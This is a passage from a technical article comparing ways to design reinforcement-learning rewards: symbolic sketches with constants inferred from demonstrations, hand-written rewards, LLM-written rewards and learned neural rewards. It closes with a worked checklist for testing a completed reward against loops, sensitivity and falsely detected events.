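| KeyCorridor | 7 × 7 | 10 × 10 and 16 × 16 |
| ObstructedMaze | Two rooms | Nine rooms |

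The objects and doors appear in random places, so an agent can't memorize a route. The score is the average return under the default reward, which never exceeds 1. Zhou and Li plot it against the number of environment steps, including those used to search for constants.

The comparison included PPO and AGAC agents trained on the default reward alone. It also included RIDE, which adds a bonus for actions that affect the environment, and GAIL and GAN-GCL, which use a neural network to learn from demonstrations.

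On DoorKey, the sketch produced good agents in fewer steps than PPO or AGAC needed with the default reward, while GAIL, GAN-GCL and RIDE stayed close to zero. On KeyCorridor, the sketch needed far fewer steps than AGAC with the default reward, which had held the record for that task. GAIL and GAN-GCL failed again. The sketch also beat AGAC on ObstructedMaze. The 2021 paper omits the weaker methods on ObstructedMaze, but the 2022 paper reports that all three failed on every task.

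The algorithm reached an average return of 0.8 on DoorKey and KeyCorridor in about as many steps with one demonstration as with ten. It needed about six demonstrations on ObstructedMaze, where the 2022 method reached 0.7 with one.

The failure of GAIL and GAN-GCL on DoorKey is surprising because plain PPO eventually solved the task without demonstrations. Zhou and Li don't analyse the cause. With ten demonstrations and random layouts, a network may learn to recognise the expert by details unrelated to progress. The baselines may also have had unsuitable settings. RIDE is designed for exploration, yet it did worse than plain PPO. The 2022 paper uses identical hyperparameters for all methods, and settings that suit one method can hold back another.

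The size of the advantage shown in the curves is also somewhat uncertain, because Zhou and Li report only the better of two network designs for each task and don't say how many random seeds they used.

### Reusing the constants in larger mazes

The larger mazes test the reward itself more cleanly, because the agent trains from scratch with fixed constants and no demonstrations. In the small maze, the constants change while the agent learns, so its success may depend on the whole sequence of reward functions.

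In all the larger mazes, agents with Zhou and Li's completed rewards needed fewer steps than agents with the default reward. This makes sense because the programs refer to events, such as unlocking a door, rather than positions on a map. A neural reward trained on small mazes would have to recognise the same events in layouts it wasn't trained on.

The 2022 results are less consistent. The main text of *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* reports that the learned constants clearly reduced the number of steps needed in both larger KeyCorridor mazes. Its appendix reports that in a maze labelled S4R4, the learned constants needed about as many steps as the default reward.

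Zhou and Li also had three reward machines to choose from when presenting that paper's nine-room result. The machine that revises earlier rewards did best in the two-room maze but worst in the nine-room maze, and the main text presents one of the other two. If Zhou and Li chose that one after seeing the nine-room results, its advantage over the default reward is partly due to selection. A designer with several candidate sketches should compare them in a maze close to the intended size, since the ranking in a small maze may not hold in a larger one.

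### The same sketch with random constants

Beating the default reward doesn't prove that the constants matter, because any sensible reward for intermediate steps might do it. Zhou and Li therefore kept each sketch and replaced the learned constants with random ones that satisfied the symbolic constraint. They tried three such assignments per task in the larger mazes:

| | DoorKey | KeyCorridor | ObstructedMaze |
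|---|---|---|---|
| Random constants, 2021 | Faster than the default reward | Slower than the default reward | Competitive early on, then declined |
| Learned constants, 2021 | Fastest | Fastest | No such decline |
| Random constants, 2022 | Some success | No success | Not reported |
| Learned constants, 2022 | Much better | About as fast as the default reward | Not reported |

On DoorKey, the structure and the constraint were enough to improve performance, and the right constants improved it further. On KeyCorridor, a sketch with bad constants did worse than no sketch. This supports the original argument for the method, that people can often write a good structure without knowing the right constants.

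However, three draws are a small sample. Even if a fifth of the allowed assignments were good, three independent draws would miss them about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

The random assignments also weren't spread evenly over the allowed region. Zhou and Li produced them by minimising only the constraint penalty, which has no effect once an assignment satisfies the constraint. Many of them therefore probably lie near a boundary, where, for instance, the reward for picking up the key and the penalty for dropping it almost cancel. Assignments drawn evenly from the region could do better or worse.

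### Weaker constraints

Zhou and Li also weakened or removed the constraints and let the algorithms infer the constants from demonstrations:

| Task and constraint | Adversarial algorithm (2021) | Hierarchical method (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, none | About as fast as the default reward | Good agents, but slower than with the constraint |
| KeyCorridor, none | Not reported | Failed |
| ObstructedMaze, none | Not reported | Failed |
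| KeyCorridor, signs only | Faster than the default reward, but less stable than with the full constraint | Similar return, in fewer steps |
| ObstructedMaze, signs only | Not reported | Similar return |

The hierarchical method failed on the two harder tasks until the designer specified which events were good and which were bad. After that, the relations between the holes made little difference to the final return. The demonstrations evidently didn't show which events were good or bad, although one might expect them to, since experts rarely do harmful things. The method therefore relied more on the designer's knowledge than the phrase "learned from demonstrations" suggests.

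The 2021 results on DoorKey are consistent with this. The sketch did about as well as the default reward when it had demonstrations but no constraint, and random constants that satisfied the constraint beat the default reward without any demonstrations. The two tests used different maze sizes and networks, so their results can't be compared directly, but they suggest that a constraint made of a few inequalities can help as much as ten demonstrations.

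### The same sketch with hand-set constants

For a designer deciding whether to fill the holes by hand, the most relevant experiment is the KeyCorridor comparison in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*. It starts with these constants:

?1 = 1, ?4 = 0.5, ?5 = ?6 = 0.1, ?2 = ?3 = 0, ?7 = ?8 = −0.1

They reward picking up the ball, unlocking the door, opening doors and dropping the key once it is no longer needed. They penalize closing doors and picking up the used key again. (The diagram seems to number some holes differently from the KeyCorridor sketch described earlier.) Zhou and Li trained agents on four versions of the reward:

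| Structure | Constants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reward machine | Set by hand | No success after 5 million steps |
| Symbolic reward machine | The same | Better |
| Symbolic reward machine | Two changed by hand, to ?2 = 0.1 and ?6 = 0 | Better still |
| Symbolic reward machine | Inferred from demonstrations | Best |

The two changes probably start rewarding the agent for finding the key and stop rewarding it for dropping it afterwards, judging by the numbering elsewhere in the paper. So both the structure and the constants mattered, and a person could improve the constants with a small revision.

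The hand-set constants were a weak baseline, though. They break the KeyCorridor constraint that limits the reward for opening doors, because opening a door earns 0.2 more than closing one and finding the key earns nothing. A designer who checked them against the constraint would have rejected them before training.

The same arithmetic may explain why the symbolic machine did better than the plain one. In the full version of the symbolic machine, the limit is zero because finding the key earns no reward. An agent looking for the key therefore gets nothing for opening doors, while the plain machine gives it 0.1 each time. If the symbolic machine in this experiment has the same limit, its counters helped by switching off a misleading reward, and the experiment is poor evidence that they guided the agent's search for the key.

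### Is the comparison fair?

The sketches contained much more information about the task than GAIL and GAN-GCL received. Someone had listed the relevant events, written predicates to detect them in the simulator, added memory for opened doors, and ruled out the obvious loops. GAIL had to learn everything from demonstrations. Its failure shows how useful this knowledge is in a maze, but it doesn't show that Zhou and Li's inference method is better than GAIL's.

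A fairer test would give the neural methods the same knowledge, for example by adding the program's event labels and counters to the network's inputs. Zhou and Li didn't try this. The most informative comparisons keep the sketch and change only the constants. These are the random assignments and the single hand-set example with its revision.

Neither paper compares the inferred constants with constants found by a search that trains agents. Such a search might find equally good constants on KeyCorridor in twenty or fifty trial runs. The papers also don't compare inference with an experienced designer given the same amount of time, or measure how long the sketches took to write. That time matters most for ObstructedMaze, whose sketch has twelve holes and elaborate rules for revising rewards. Both papers list reducing the human effort as future work.

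All the tasks are also grid worlds, where a program can detect events without error, so the results don't show how well the method works when a predicate sometimes fails to detect that the door was unlocked.

### How people write rewards by hand

Most hand-written rewards come from trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten publications that train driving agents with reinforcement learning and obtained descriptions of the reward design process for eight of them. In all eight cases, researchers wrote a weighted sum of features, then adjusted the weights or features by hand until the agent drove acceptably. The paper also cites informal conversations that suggest trial and error is common in other fields.

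Published descriptions of reward functions are often too incomplete to check the result. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. The discount factor affects whether an agent gains by repeating a loop, so a list of constants is not enough to judge a reward.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) confirmed through computational experiments that a reward can be overfitted to one learning algorithm and its hyperparameters, so that it works less well with others. They then observed experts designing rewards under controlled conditions and found the same kind of overfitting.

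Zhou and Li's DoorKey constants passed a weak version of this test, since both PPO and AGAC agents learned well from the same program in the larger maze. But the two agents shared a network design, and a very different algorithm might need different constants.

Booth and colleagues also found that experts tend to judge each state-action pair separately, by how good it is compared with the others. This is a mistake because agents maximize total reward. The food-and-water task from Singh and colleagues shows this problem clearly. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) used a modified version of the task in a study of 11 practitioners, and cites Booth and colleagues' finding that practitioners struggle with it.

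Suppose a designer gives the agent 1 point per step when it is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it is only hungry, and −1 when it is both. The ranking of the conditions is correct. In a simplified round trip, the agent walks five steps to the food, eats for five steps, becomes thirsty and walks five steps back to the water. That earns

(5 · 0.5 + 5 · 1 − 5 · 1) / 15 ≈ 0.17 points per step

An agent that never leaves the water is thirsty on about one step in eleven and merely hungry on the rest. It earns

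(10 · 0.5 − 1) / 11 ≈ 0.36 points per step

so the better policy under this reward is to starve. With the constants that Singh and colleagues found by searching, the round trip earns about 0.15 per step and staying by the water earns about −0.01. Both sets of constants put these three conditions in the same order. Only the gaps between them differ, and the right gaps are hard to see without adding up whole trajectories.

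Symbolic constraints catch some of these mistakes because they make the designer add up constants. They wouldn't catch this one unless the designer thought to compare the round trip with staying by the water.

People can also set constants more effectively when the task is divided. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), participants tuned a reward's parameters with sliders, which amounts to filling the holes of a sketch by hand. In one condition, they looked for a single setting that worked in several grid worlds. In the other, they tuned a separate reward for each world, and an algorithm combined the results by inferring what the person wanted. Tuning separately took less time and led to better behaviour, and participants found it easier. The algorithm also improved the rewards from the first condition, so part of the benefit came from the inference. A DoorKey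 designer could similarly tune the constants separately in a few mazes and then look for one assignment that agrees with all the results.

### When the hand-written structure is the problem

More recent experiments compare hand-written rewards with programs that a language model writes and revises. The language model's programs usually perform better, as URDP's did on robot benchmarks, but better constants are not the only difference in these comparisons.

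*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to evolve reward programs for a simulated car, a running humanoid and a robot hand that opens a door. People watched pairs of videos and picked the better behaviour, and the system kept programs whose agents did well. In the final evaluation, a new group of people ranked the agents trained on expert-written rewards last in all three tasks. For driving, the expert reward's Elo score was 1,397 and REvolve's was 1,575. Under the standard Elo formula, a viewer would prefer REvolve's driving about 74% of the time.

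The expert reward for driving was in effect a filled-in sketch. Hazra and colleagues took its components from published practice and set the weights with an exhaustive grid search. The reward still performed poorly after this tuning, which suggests that the components were the problem. In the maze experiments, by contrast, Zhou and Li wrote structures that suited each task, and performance depended on the constants.

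REvolve used far more resources than went into tuning the expert rewards for this comparison. It trained 16 agents in each of seven generations, or 112 in total. One generation of driving agents occupied 16 graphics processors for about 50 hours, so a full run takes around 5,600 processor-hours. It also takes about 1,400 human judgments, from ten people per generation who each watched 20 pairs. The expert driving reward was tuned only by grid search, and the other two expert rewards came unchanged from standard software packages. Hazra and colleagues ran only two random seeds because of the resources required.

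They also trained new driving agents on the finished rewards in a different environment with heavier traffic. On a score that combines several aspects of driving, REvolve's reward reached 0.68, compared with 0.57 for Eureka's and 0.48 for the expert's. REvolve's reward still did not produce competent agents. Their cars lasted an average of only 135 of 1,000 steps, compared with 71 for the expert's reward, while a human driver completed all 1,000.

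Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, compared four kinds of reward on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and four tasks for a humanoid. Their system, RDA, has a language model revise the reward code after looking at videos of the trained agent. They measured how often the agent completed the task and how closely it followed the written instruction, as judged by GPT-4.1 from video:

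| | Success only | Human-written | Eureka | RDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop: completed the task | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Tabletop: followed the instruction | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Humanoid: completed the task | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Humanoid: followed the instruction | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

(These are the values in the paper's chart. Its text gives 0.08 and 0.25 for the human-written rewards on the humanoid tasks.)

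On the tabletop tasks, hand-written rewards worked far better than rewarding success alone, but on the humanoid tasks they nearly always failed. This may be partly because they came with the benchmarks and nobody adjusted them for this experiment. RDA could try 20 reward programs per tabletop task and 40 per humanoid task, all with the same training algorithm. If rewards overfit to algorithms, as Booth and colleagues found, a fixed reward is at a disadvantage when the algorithm changes.

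REvolve and RDA also change the structure and the constants together, so their results can't show how much better constants alone would have improved the human-written programs.

### The case for learned neural rewards

A neural reward works even when nobody can name the relevant events, an advantage the maze experiments couldn't reveal. A program can check whether an agent has unlocked a door, but it can't easily check whether a paragraph is helpful or a shirt is neatly folded. People can still recognise good examples of both, and a network can learn from their judgments. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains language models this way. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains with those predictions as its reward.

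Images cause a similar difficulty. Cabi and colleagues' robots learned from video that people had annotated, with no program to detect each event. Hazra and colleagues acknowledge that their reward programs assume access to variables such as speed and distance, and note that a real car could get some of these from its sensors and others from vision models. If the predicate for "unlocked the door" is a neural network, a designer can still read the sketch, but the reward depends on a learned component that may be wrong.

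Lee and colleagues argue that learned reward models tend to be large, computationally demanding in simulators with many parallel environments, and hard to correct when the agent misbehaves. They don't measure these drawbacks, but the scale of their experiments makes the concern about speed plausible. For the tabletop tasks, they trained an agent for 50 million steps with each reward program. A network that added one millisecond to every step would add about 14 hours per program, or 12 days for all 20. Running the network on many environments at once would reduce this considerably, and a small network might add very little. The few lines of arithmetic in a reward program take almost no time either way.

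RDA offers a compromise by using ordinary code to compute the reward at each of the millions of training steps and a large vision-language model to judge some videos of each trained agent. This doesn't always raise the completion rate. On the humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.42 and Eureka 0.52, but RDA's agents followed their instructions more closely.

Accuracy on recorded data is also a poor guide to how an agent will behave. *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and Abate, 2024) studies cases in which a reward model has a low error on its data but leads to a policy with high regret, meaning one that falls far short of the best policy. This happens mainly because training changes which situations the agent encounters. Suppose a model is exactly right on 999 of 1,000 recorded steps and gives one point too many on the other, so its average error is 0.001. If the agent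 learns to repeat that one step forever, the model's average error on the new behaviour is 1.

A sketch fitted to demonstrations can have the same fault. For example, its constants may reward juggling the key, but adding an inequality on the constants fixes this without new labels or retraining.

### Choosing between the three

A sketch is most attractive when a program can detect the important events but it is unclear how much reward each should give. If the amounts are obvious, writing them by hand is quicker, and if nobody can list the events, a learned reward may be the only option.

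| | Hand-written reward | Filled-in sketch | Learned neural reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information needed | Events, conditions and every constant | Events, conditions and usually a constraint, plus demonstrations, rankings or a task score | Demonstrations, rankings or labelled recordings, but no list of events |
| Compute | One training run for each manual revision | One combined run with demonstrations; often dozens or hundreds of runs with a search that trains agents | Training the network, then running it at every step |
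| Readability | High | High, though the program gives no reason for its constants | Low, since no single weight stands for an event |
| Transfer | Possible where the same events occur, but the constants may suit only one algorithm | Constants from small mazes worked in larger versions of the same task | Depends on how closely new situations resemble the training data |
| Typical failure | Constants that look right step by step but add up to the wrong behaviour | A missing event, or a loop that neither the constraint nor the data rules out | High predicted reward for behaviour that the data didn't cover |

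## Checking a completed reward function

A search for constants always returns an assignment, whether or not the completed reward is any good. A designer can check it in seven steps, starting with those that need no training:

| Step | What to do | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put the final constants into every constraint | Violations that the search left behind |
| 2 | Score a few good, bad and idle trajectories | Failures that earn more than successes |
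| 3 | Change each constant by 20% and score them again | Constants that work only by a narrow margin |
| 4 | Watch recordings of a trained agent | Success by the wrong means, and falsely detected events |
| 5 | Retrain with new random seeds | A lucky training run |
| 6 | Retrain with another learning algorithm | Constants that suit only one learner |
| 7 | Retrain in a changed environment | Constants that suit only one size or layout |

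Several of these steps draw on *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, which lists eight sanity checks for reward functions. One check is that a reward function should measure outcomes, not the means of reaching them, unless the designer can show that the extra rewards are safe. The DoorKey sketch would fail this check because it deliberately rewards getting the key and opening the door. The designer therefore has to keep the task score separate and show that these rewards do no harm.

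### Testing the constants against the constraints

The penalty in Zhou and Li's search can leave small constraint violations. Suppose the search ends with ?4 = 0.31 for picking up the key and ?5 = −0.30 for dropping it. Their sum is 0.01, which violates ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0. The agent then gains 0.01 in reward each time it picks up and drops the key, and an agent that rarely reaches the goal may learn to do this repeatedly. Lowering ?5 to −0.31 fixes the problem without another search.

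### Ranking a few trajectories

The second step needs trajectories that a person can easily rank from better to worse. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Both returns could be estimated for nine published driving rewards, and seven of those gave the crash the higher return.

This DoorKey example uses the constants ?1 = 1, ?2 = 0.6, ?3 = −0.1, ?4 = 0.5 and ?5 = −0.5, which satisfy the three-line constraint, and a discount factor of 0.99. The five made-up trajectories below are from the same maze and are listed from best to worst, except that the designer considers the last two equally useless.

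| Trajectory | Events | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Quick success | Key at step 10, door at 20, goal at 30 | 1.68 |
| Slow success | Key at step 80, door at 100, goal at 120 | 0.74 |
| Unfinished | Key at step 10, door at 20, then nothing | 0.94 |
| Juggling | Key at step 10, then 50 rounds of dropping it and picking it up | 0.31 |
| Idle | None | 0 |

The unfinished trajectory fails the task but earns a higher return than the slow success. This error comes from discounting later rewards, since the undiscounted returns are 2.1 for the slow success and 1.1 for the unfinished trajectory. The best policy doesn't change, because an agent that has unlocked the door still gains by walking on to the goal. But a designer who compared two half-trained agents by their returns could keep the one that never finishes the task.

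All the holes that matter here are amounts, so the requirement that the slow success should win is a linear condition:

0.30·?1 ≥ 0.45·?2 + 0.46·?4

The current constants give 0.30 on the left side of the inequality and 0.50 on the right. Lowering ?2 to 0.3 and ?4 to 0.2, and setting ?5 to −0.2 to match, reduces the right side to 0.23. The slow success then earns 0.50 and the unfinished trajectory 0.43. The designer can also add the inequality to the symbolic constraint and run the search again.

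*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduces a score for a whole ranking, called the trajectory alignment coefficient:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)·(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement.

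The five DoorKey trajectories make ten pairs. With the original constants, the reward orders eight pairs as the designer does, reverses one, and separates the one pair that the designer tied, so σ = 7/√(9·10) ≈ 0.74. The new constants correct the reversed pair and raise σ to 9/√(9·10) ≈ 0.95. It stays below 1 because juggling still earns more than idling, and the designer ranked them equally.

A reward function can have a high coefficient and still contain a serious mistake. In an example from the same paper, a successful drive earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 50. A car that crashes on 10% of its trips then averages 0.9·10 − 0.1·50 = 4 points, so the reward function ranks it above a parked car. Most people would prefer the parked car, but because this is the only wrong pair out of six, the coefficient is still 0.67. The designer should read the list of misranked pairs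 as well as the score.

For risky tasks, it is also worth calculating how much risk the reward allows. With the same three values, driving and parking are equally good when one trip in six ends in a crash, since (5/6)·10 − (1/6)·50 = 0. Lowering that rate to one crash in 10,000 trips would take a crash penalty of about 100,000 points. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* applies this test to the nine driving rewards, one of which was for a racing game. By its rough estimates, even the strictest would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States.

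### Choosing the trajectories

The trajectories should show different kinds of behaviour, since ranking ten similar successes gives little information about failures. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* uses trajectories from agents partly trained on different rewards. In its small food-and-water task, coefficients computed from 12 trajectories correlated closely with those computed from 1,200.

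They should also start from the same state or the same distribution of states. Otherwise, potential-based shaping can reorder them even though it doesn't change which policy is best.

Driving involves too many situations to cover with a short list. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it impractical to check by hand whether a driving reward encourages unwanted behaviour, and suggests starting from software that automatically generates critical traffic scenarios.

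Some evidence suggests that the coefficient helps people choose rewards. In a study for *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for the food-and-water task. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% when they also saw the coefficient. This was an easy test for the coefficient, because the "expert" ranking used to compute it came from the same task score used to judge the agents.

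The study in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* was closer to filling a sketch. Eleven practitioners tuned eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. All of them saw the returns of recorded landings, and six also saw the coefficient after every change. Agents trained on the final weights from those six touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five's weights.

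The second figure has a standard error of 20 percentage points. With five people, one nearly perfect reward and four useless ones would produce about that much error, so a single participant could have changed the result considerably. Seeing the coefficient also didn't save people much work. Those who saw it made 44 adjustments on average, compared with 50 for the others.

The same paper turns the coefficient into a smooth loss function, so a search can maximize the coefficient directly. A designer who does this needs new trajectories to check the reward function, because the search has already fitted the constants to the old ones.

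### Changing each constant by 20%

The revised DoorKey constants rank the five trajectories correctly, but raising one of them by 20% makes the ranking wrong. If ?4 rises from 0.2 to 0.24 and ?5 stays at −0.2, each round of juggling earns about 0.038 instead of losing 0.002. Fifty rounds bring the juggling trajectory to 1.29, above the 1.20 for the quick success.

This happened because ?4 + ?5 was exactly on the boundary of its constraint. With ?5 set to −0.3, the designer's order holds after a 20% change in any one constant. The order comes closest to failing when ?1 is lowered to 0.8, which leaves the slow success at 0.44 and the unfinished trajectory at 0.43.

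None of the five trajectories closes the door, so the test doesn't cover ?3. In a trajectory with five closings, changing ?3 from −0.1 to −0.12 lowers the total penalty from 0.3 to 0.24, because the program then penalizes two closings instead of three.

With ?3 = −0.1, the third closing is exactly at the program's limit. In exact arithmetic, 3·(−0.1) + 0.3 is zero, but double-precision arithmetic gives a tiny negative number, so the program skips the penalty. A value of −0.09 avoids the tie.

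If a reward function fails a sensitivity test, its constraints usually need a wider margin. If small changes keep switching a branch on or off, it is better to change the structure and use a fixed number in the condition.

### Watching what the agent does

An agent can achieve a high task score in a way that nobody wanted. Lee and colleagues show this with a humanoid robot that was supposed to walk behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. When trained with an early reward from their system, RDA, the robot achieved complete success on the task but moved the package by leaning its torso on it. A vision-language model rated this behavior 0.30 out of 1 for following the instruction.

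RDA's language model diagnosed the problem from the video and the reward logs and changed the structure of the reward. The new program took the smaller of the two hands' contact values, so touching the box with only one hand earned nothing. It also multiplied the reward for moving the box by this value, so pushing with the torso no longer earned that reward, however heavily the reward was weighted. After further rounds, the rating rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the human-written reward.

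Lee and colleagues tested which part of RDA mattered by adding its parts to Eureka one at a time on two tasks. Resuming training from saved agents raised the instruction rating only from 0.31 to 0.35. Analysing videos as well raised it to 0.82 and increased the success rate from 0.55 to 0.83.

These ratings come from GPT-4.1, which judged each of five videos four times on a five-point scale. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such models judge fine visual detail imperfectly. A designer with only one reward to check can watch the videos instead.

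When the behaviour looks wrong, the designer must find out whether the reward or the training is at fault. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests editing the recorded trajectory as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour, then comparing the two returns. Suppose a DoorKey agent closes the door behind it at step 22, which incurs a penalty of 0.1 and delays the goal from step 30 to step 34. After discounting, the recorded trajectory's return is about 0.11 lower than the edited one's, so the reward already discourages closing the door and the agent probably needs more training. If the edited trajectory had the lower return, the reward would need changing.

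If the task score rises while the behaviour gets worse, the score is a poor measure. Searching for new constants won't help, because the search will still select constants that raise that score. The designer should correct the score first. For the package, that could mean counting only deliveries in which both hands stay on the box. The old constants may then be good enough, or the sketch may need a new event.

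### Events that the agent can trigger falsely

A predicate can report an event that never happened. MiniGrid programs can read the true state of the door, but a robot may have to judge it from a camera. Suppose the camera software wrongly reports an unlocking on 5% of steps when the agent stares at a yellow wall. With ?2 = 0.3, an agent that stares forever collects

0.05 · 0.3 / (1 − 0.99) = 1.5

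which is more than the quick success earns with the revised constants, 1.17.

This failure shows up as a mismatch between the program's log and the video. For example, the log might contain 14 unlockings in an episode where a viewer sees none. Episodes with unusually high returns are the best ones to check first, since an agent that has learned to exploit the detector will trigger it often.

Changing the constants is a poor remedy, because a smaller ?2 also reduces the reward for actually unlocking the door. Constraints don't help either, since they restrict the size of the reward, not whether the event took place. The designer has to change the structure by improving the predicate or adding a second test, such as requiring the agent to be next to the door and holding the key. Rewarding only the first unlocking in each episode limits the unearned reward to 0.3 per episode, even if the detector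 stays unreliable.

### Retraining the agent

Retraining with fresh seeds shows whether the search picked a lucky run. To check whether the constants work for other learners, the designer also needs to train with at least one other algorithm. Booth and colleagues found that rewards can overfit to the algorithm used during design, and *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests that they may also overfit to the length of the trial runs. Designers often test candidates briefly and then train the final agent for much longer, so some of the training runs in the check should be full length.

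Small tasks allow thorough testing. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* evaluated each reward with three learning algorithms, 18 combinations of settings per algorithm and ten seeds per combination, or 540 training runs per reward. For DoorKey, two algorithms with five seeds each would be enough to reveal a large difference.

If one algorithm succeeds and the other fails, the designer should first try the failing one with different learning rates. If it still fails, the constants probably suit only the one that succeeded. The designer can keep the structure, but the search should score each assignment of constants by its average result with both algorithms.

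Constants that passed every earlier test can fail when the environment changes. Suppose that in a larger DoorKey maze every event takes twice as many steps. With ?2 = 0.3 and ?4 = 0.2, the slow success now has a return of 0.17 and the unfinished trajectory 0.36, so the unfinished trajectory again wrongly ranks higher. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to about 0.995 restores the old returns almost exactly, without changing the constants. The ranking is therefore worth repeating before training in a new environment.

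### Constants that help early and hurt later

A large reward for picking up the key may help an agent find it early in training, but distract the agent once it has learned the way. The typical sign is a task score that rises and then falls during training. Zhou and Li saw this pattern with the random constants they tried in ObstructedMaze. The designer should therefore compare the agent's best and final scores, and not report only the best.

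*RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test which reward suits an agent at its current skill level. The method saves the agent during training, makes one copy for each candidate reward, trains each copy briefly and compares the copies on the same task score. All the copies start with the same abilities, so differences in earlier training can't affect the comparison. The method repeats this test at several points in training.

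The early comparisons were unreliable. This can happen in DoorKey, where an agent that has never opened the door gets the same rewards whatever the value of ?3, so its progress can't show which value is best. Wu and colleagues therefore trust a comparison only if the winner leads by a clear margin and keeps winning when they repeat it. They use one reward alone if it wins throughout, but switch to another if that one reliably overtakes it later.

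They tested this on a robot arm that opens a cabinet. One reward gave frequent guidance and the other followed the task more closely. The table gives average success scores over eight seeds:

| Training | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Task-based reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| The same, with extra training to match the cost of the tests | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Guiding reward first, then an early switch | 0.389 | 0.163 |
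| Guiding reward first, then a later switch | 0.233 | 0.089 |

Extra training led to a peak score nearly as high as an early switch did, but the final scores were very different. Even with the early switch, the agent lost more than half of its best score by the end. Wu and colleagues also warn that results varied widely between seeds.

The method worked less consistently with rewards that a language model had written. For one group of these, the preprint gives the schedule chosen in advance a score of 0.298 in one table and 0.125 in another, so it is hard to tell whether the schedule helped. Every method reached the maximum on a ball-balancing task and failed on a cube-stacking task, so neither task could show which reward was better.

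For a sketch, the candidates can be two assignments, such as one with ?4 = 0.2 and one with ?4 = 0.05. If the first works better early in training and the second works better later, the designer can keep the structure and switch constants during training. To get a single reusable program, the designer can write the change into the structure, for instance by rewarding the agent for the key only until it has reached the goal in some number of episodes. The program then needs a memory that lasts across episodes and starts empty for each new agent.
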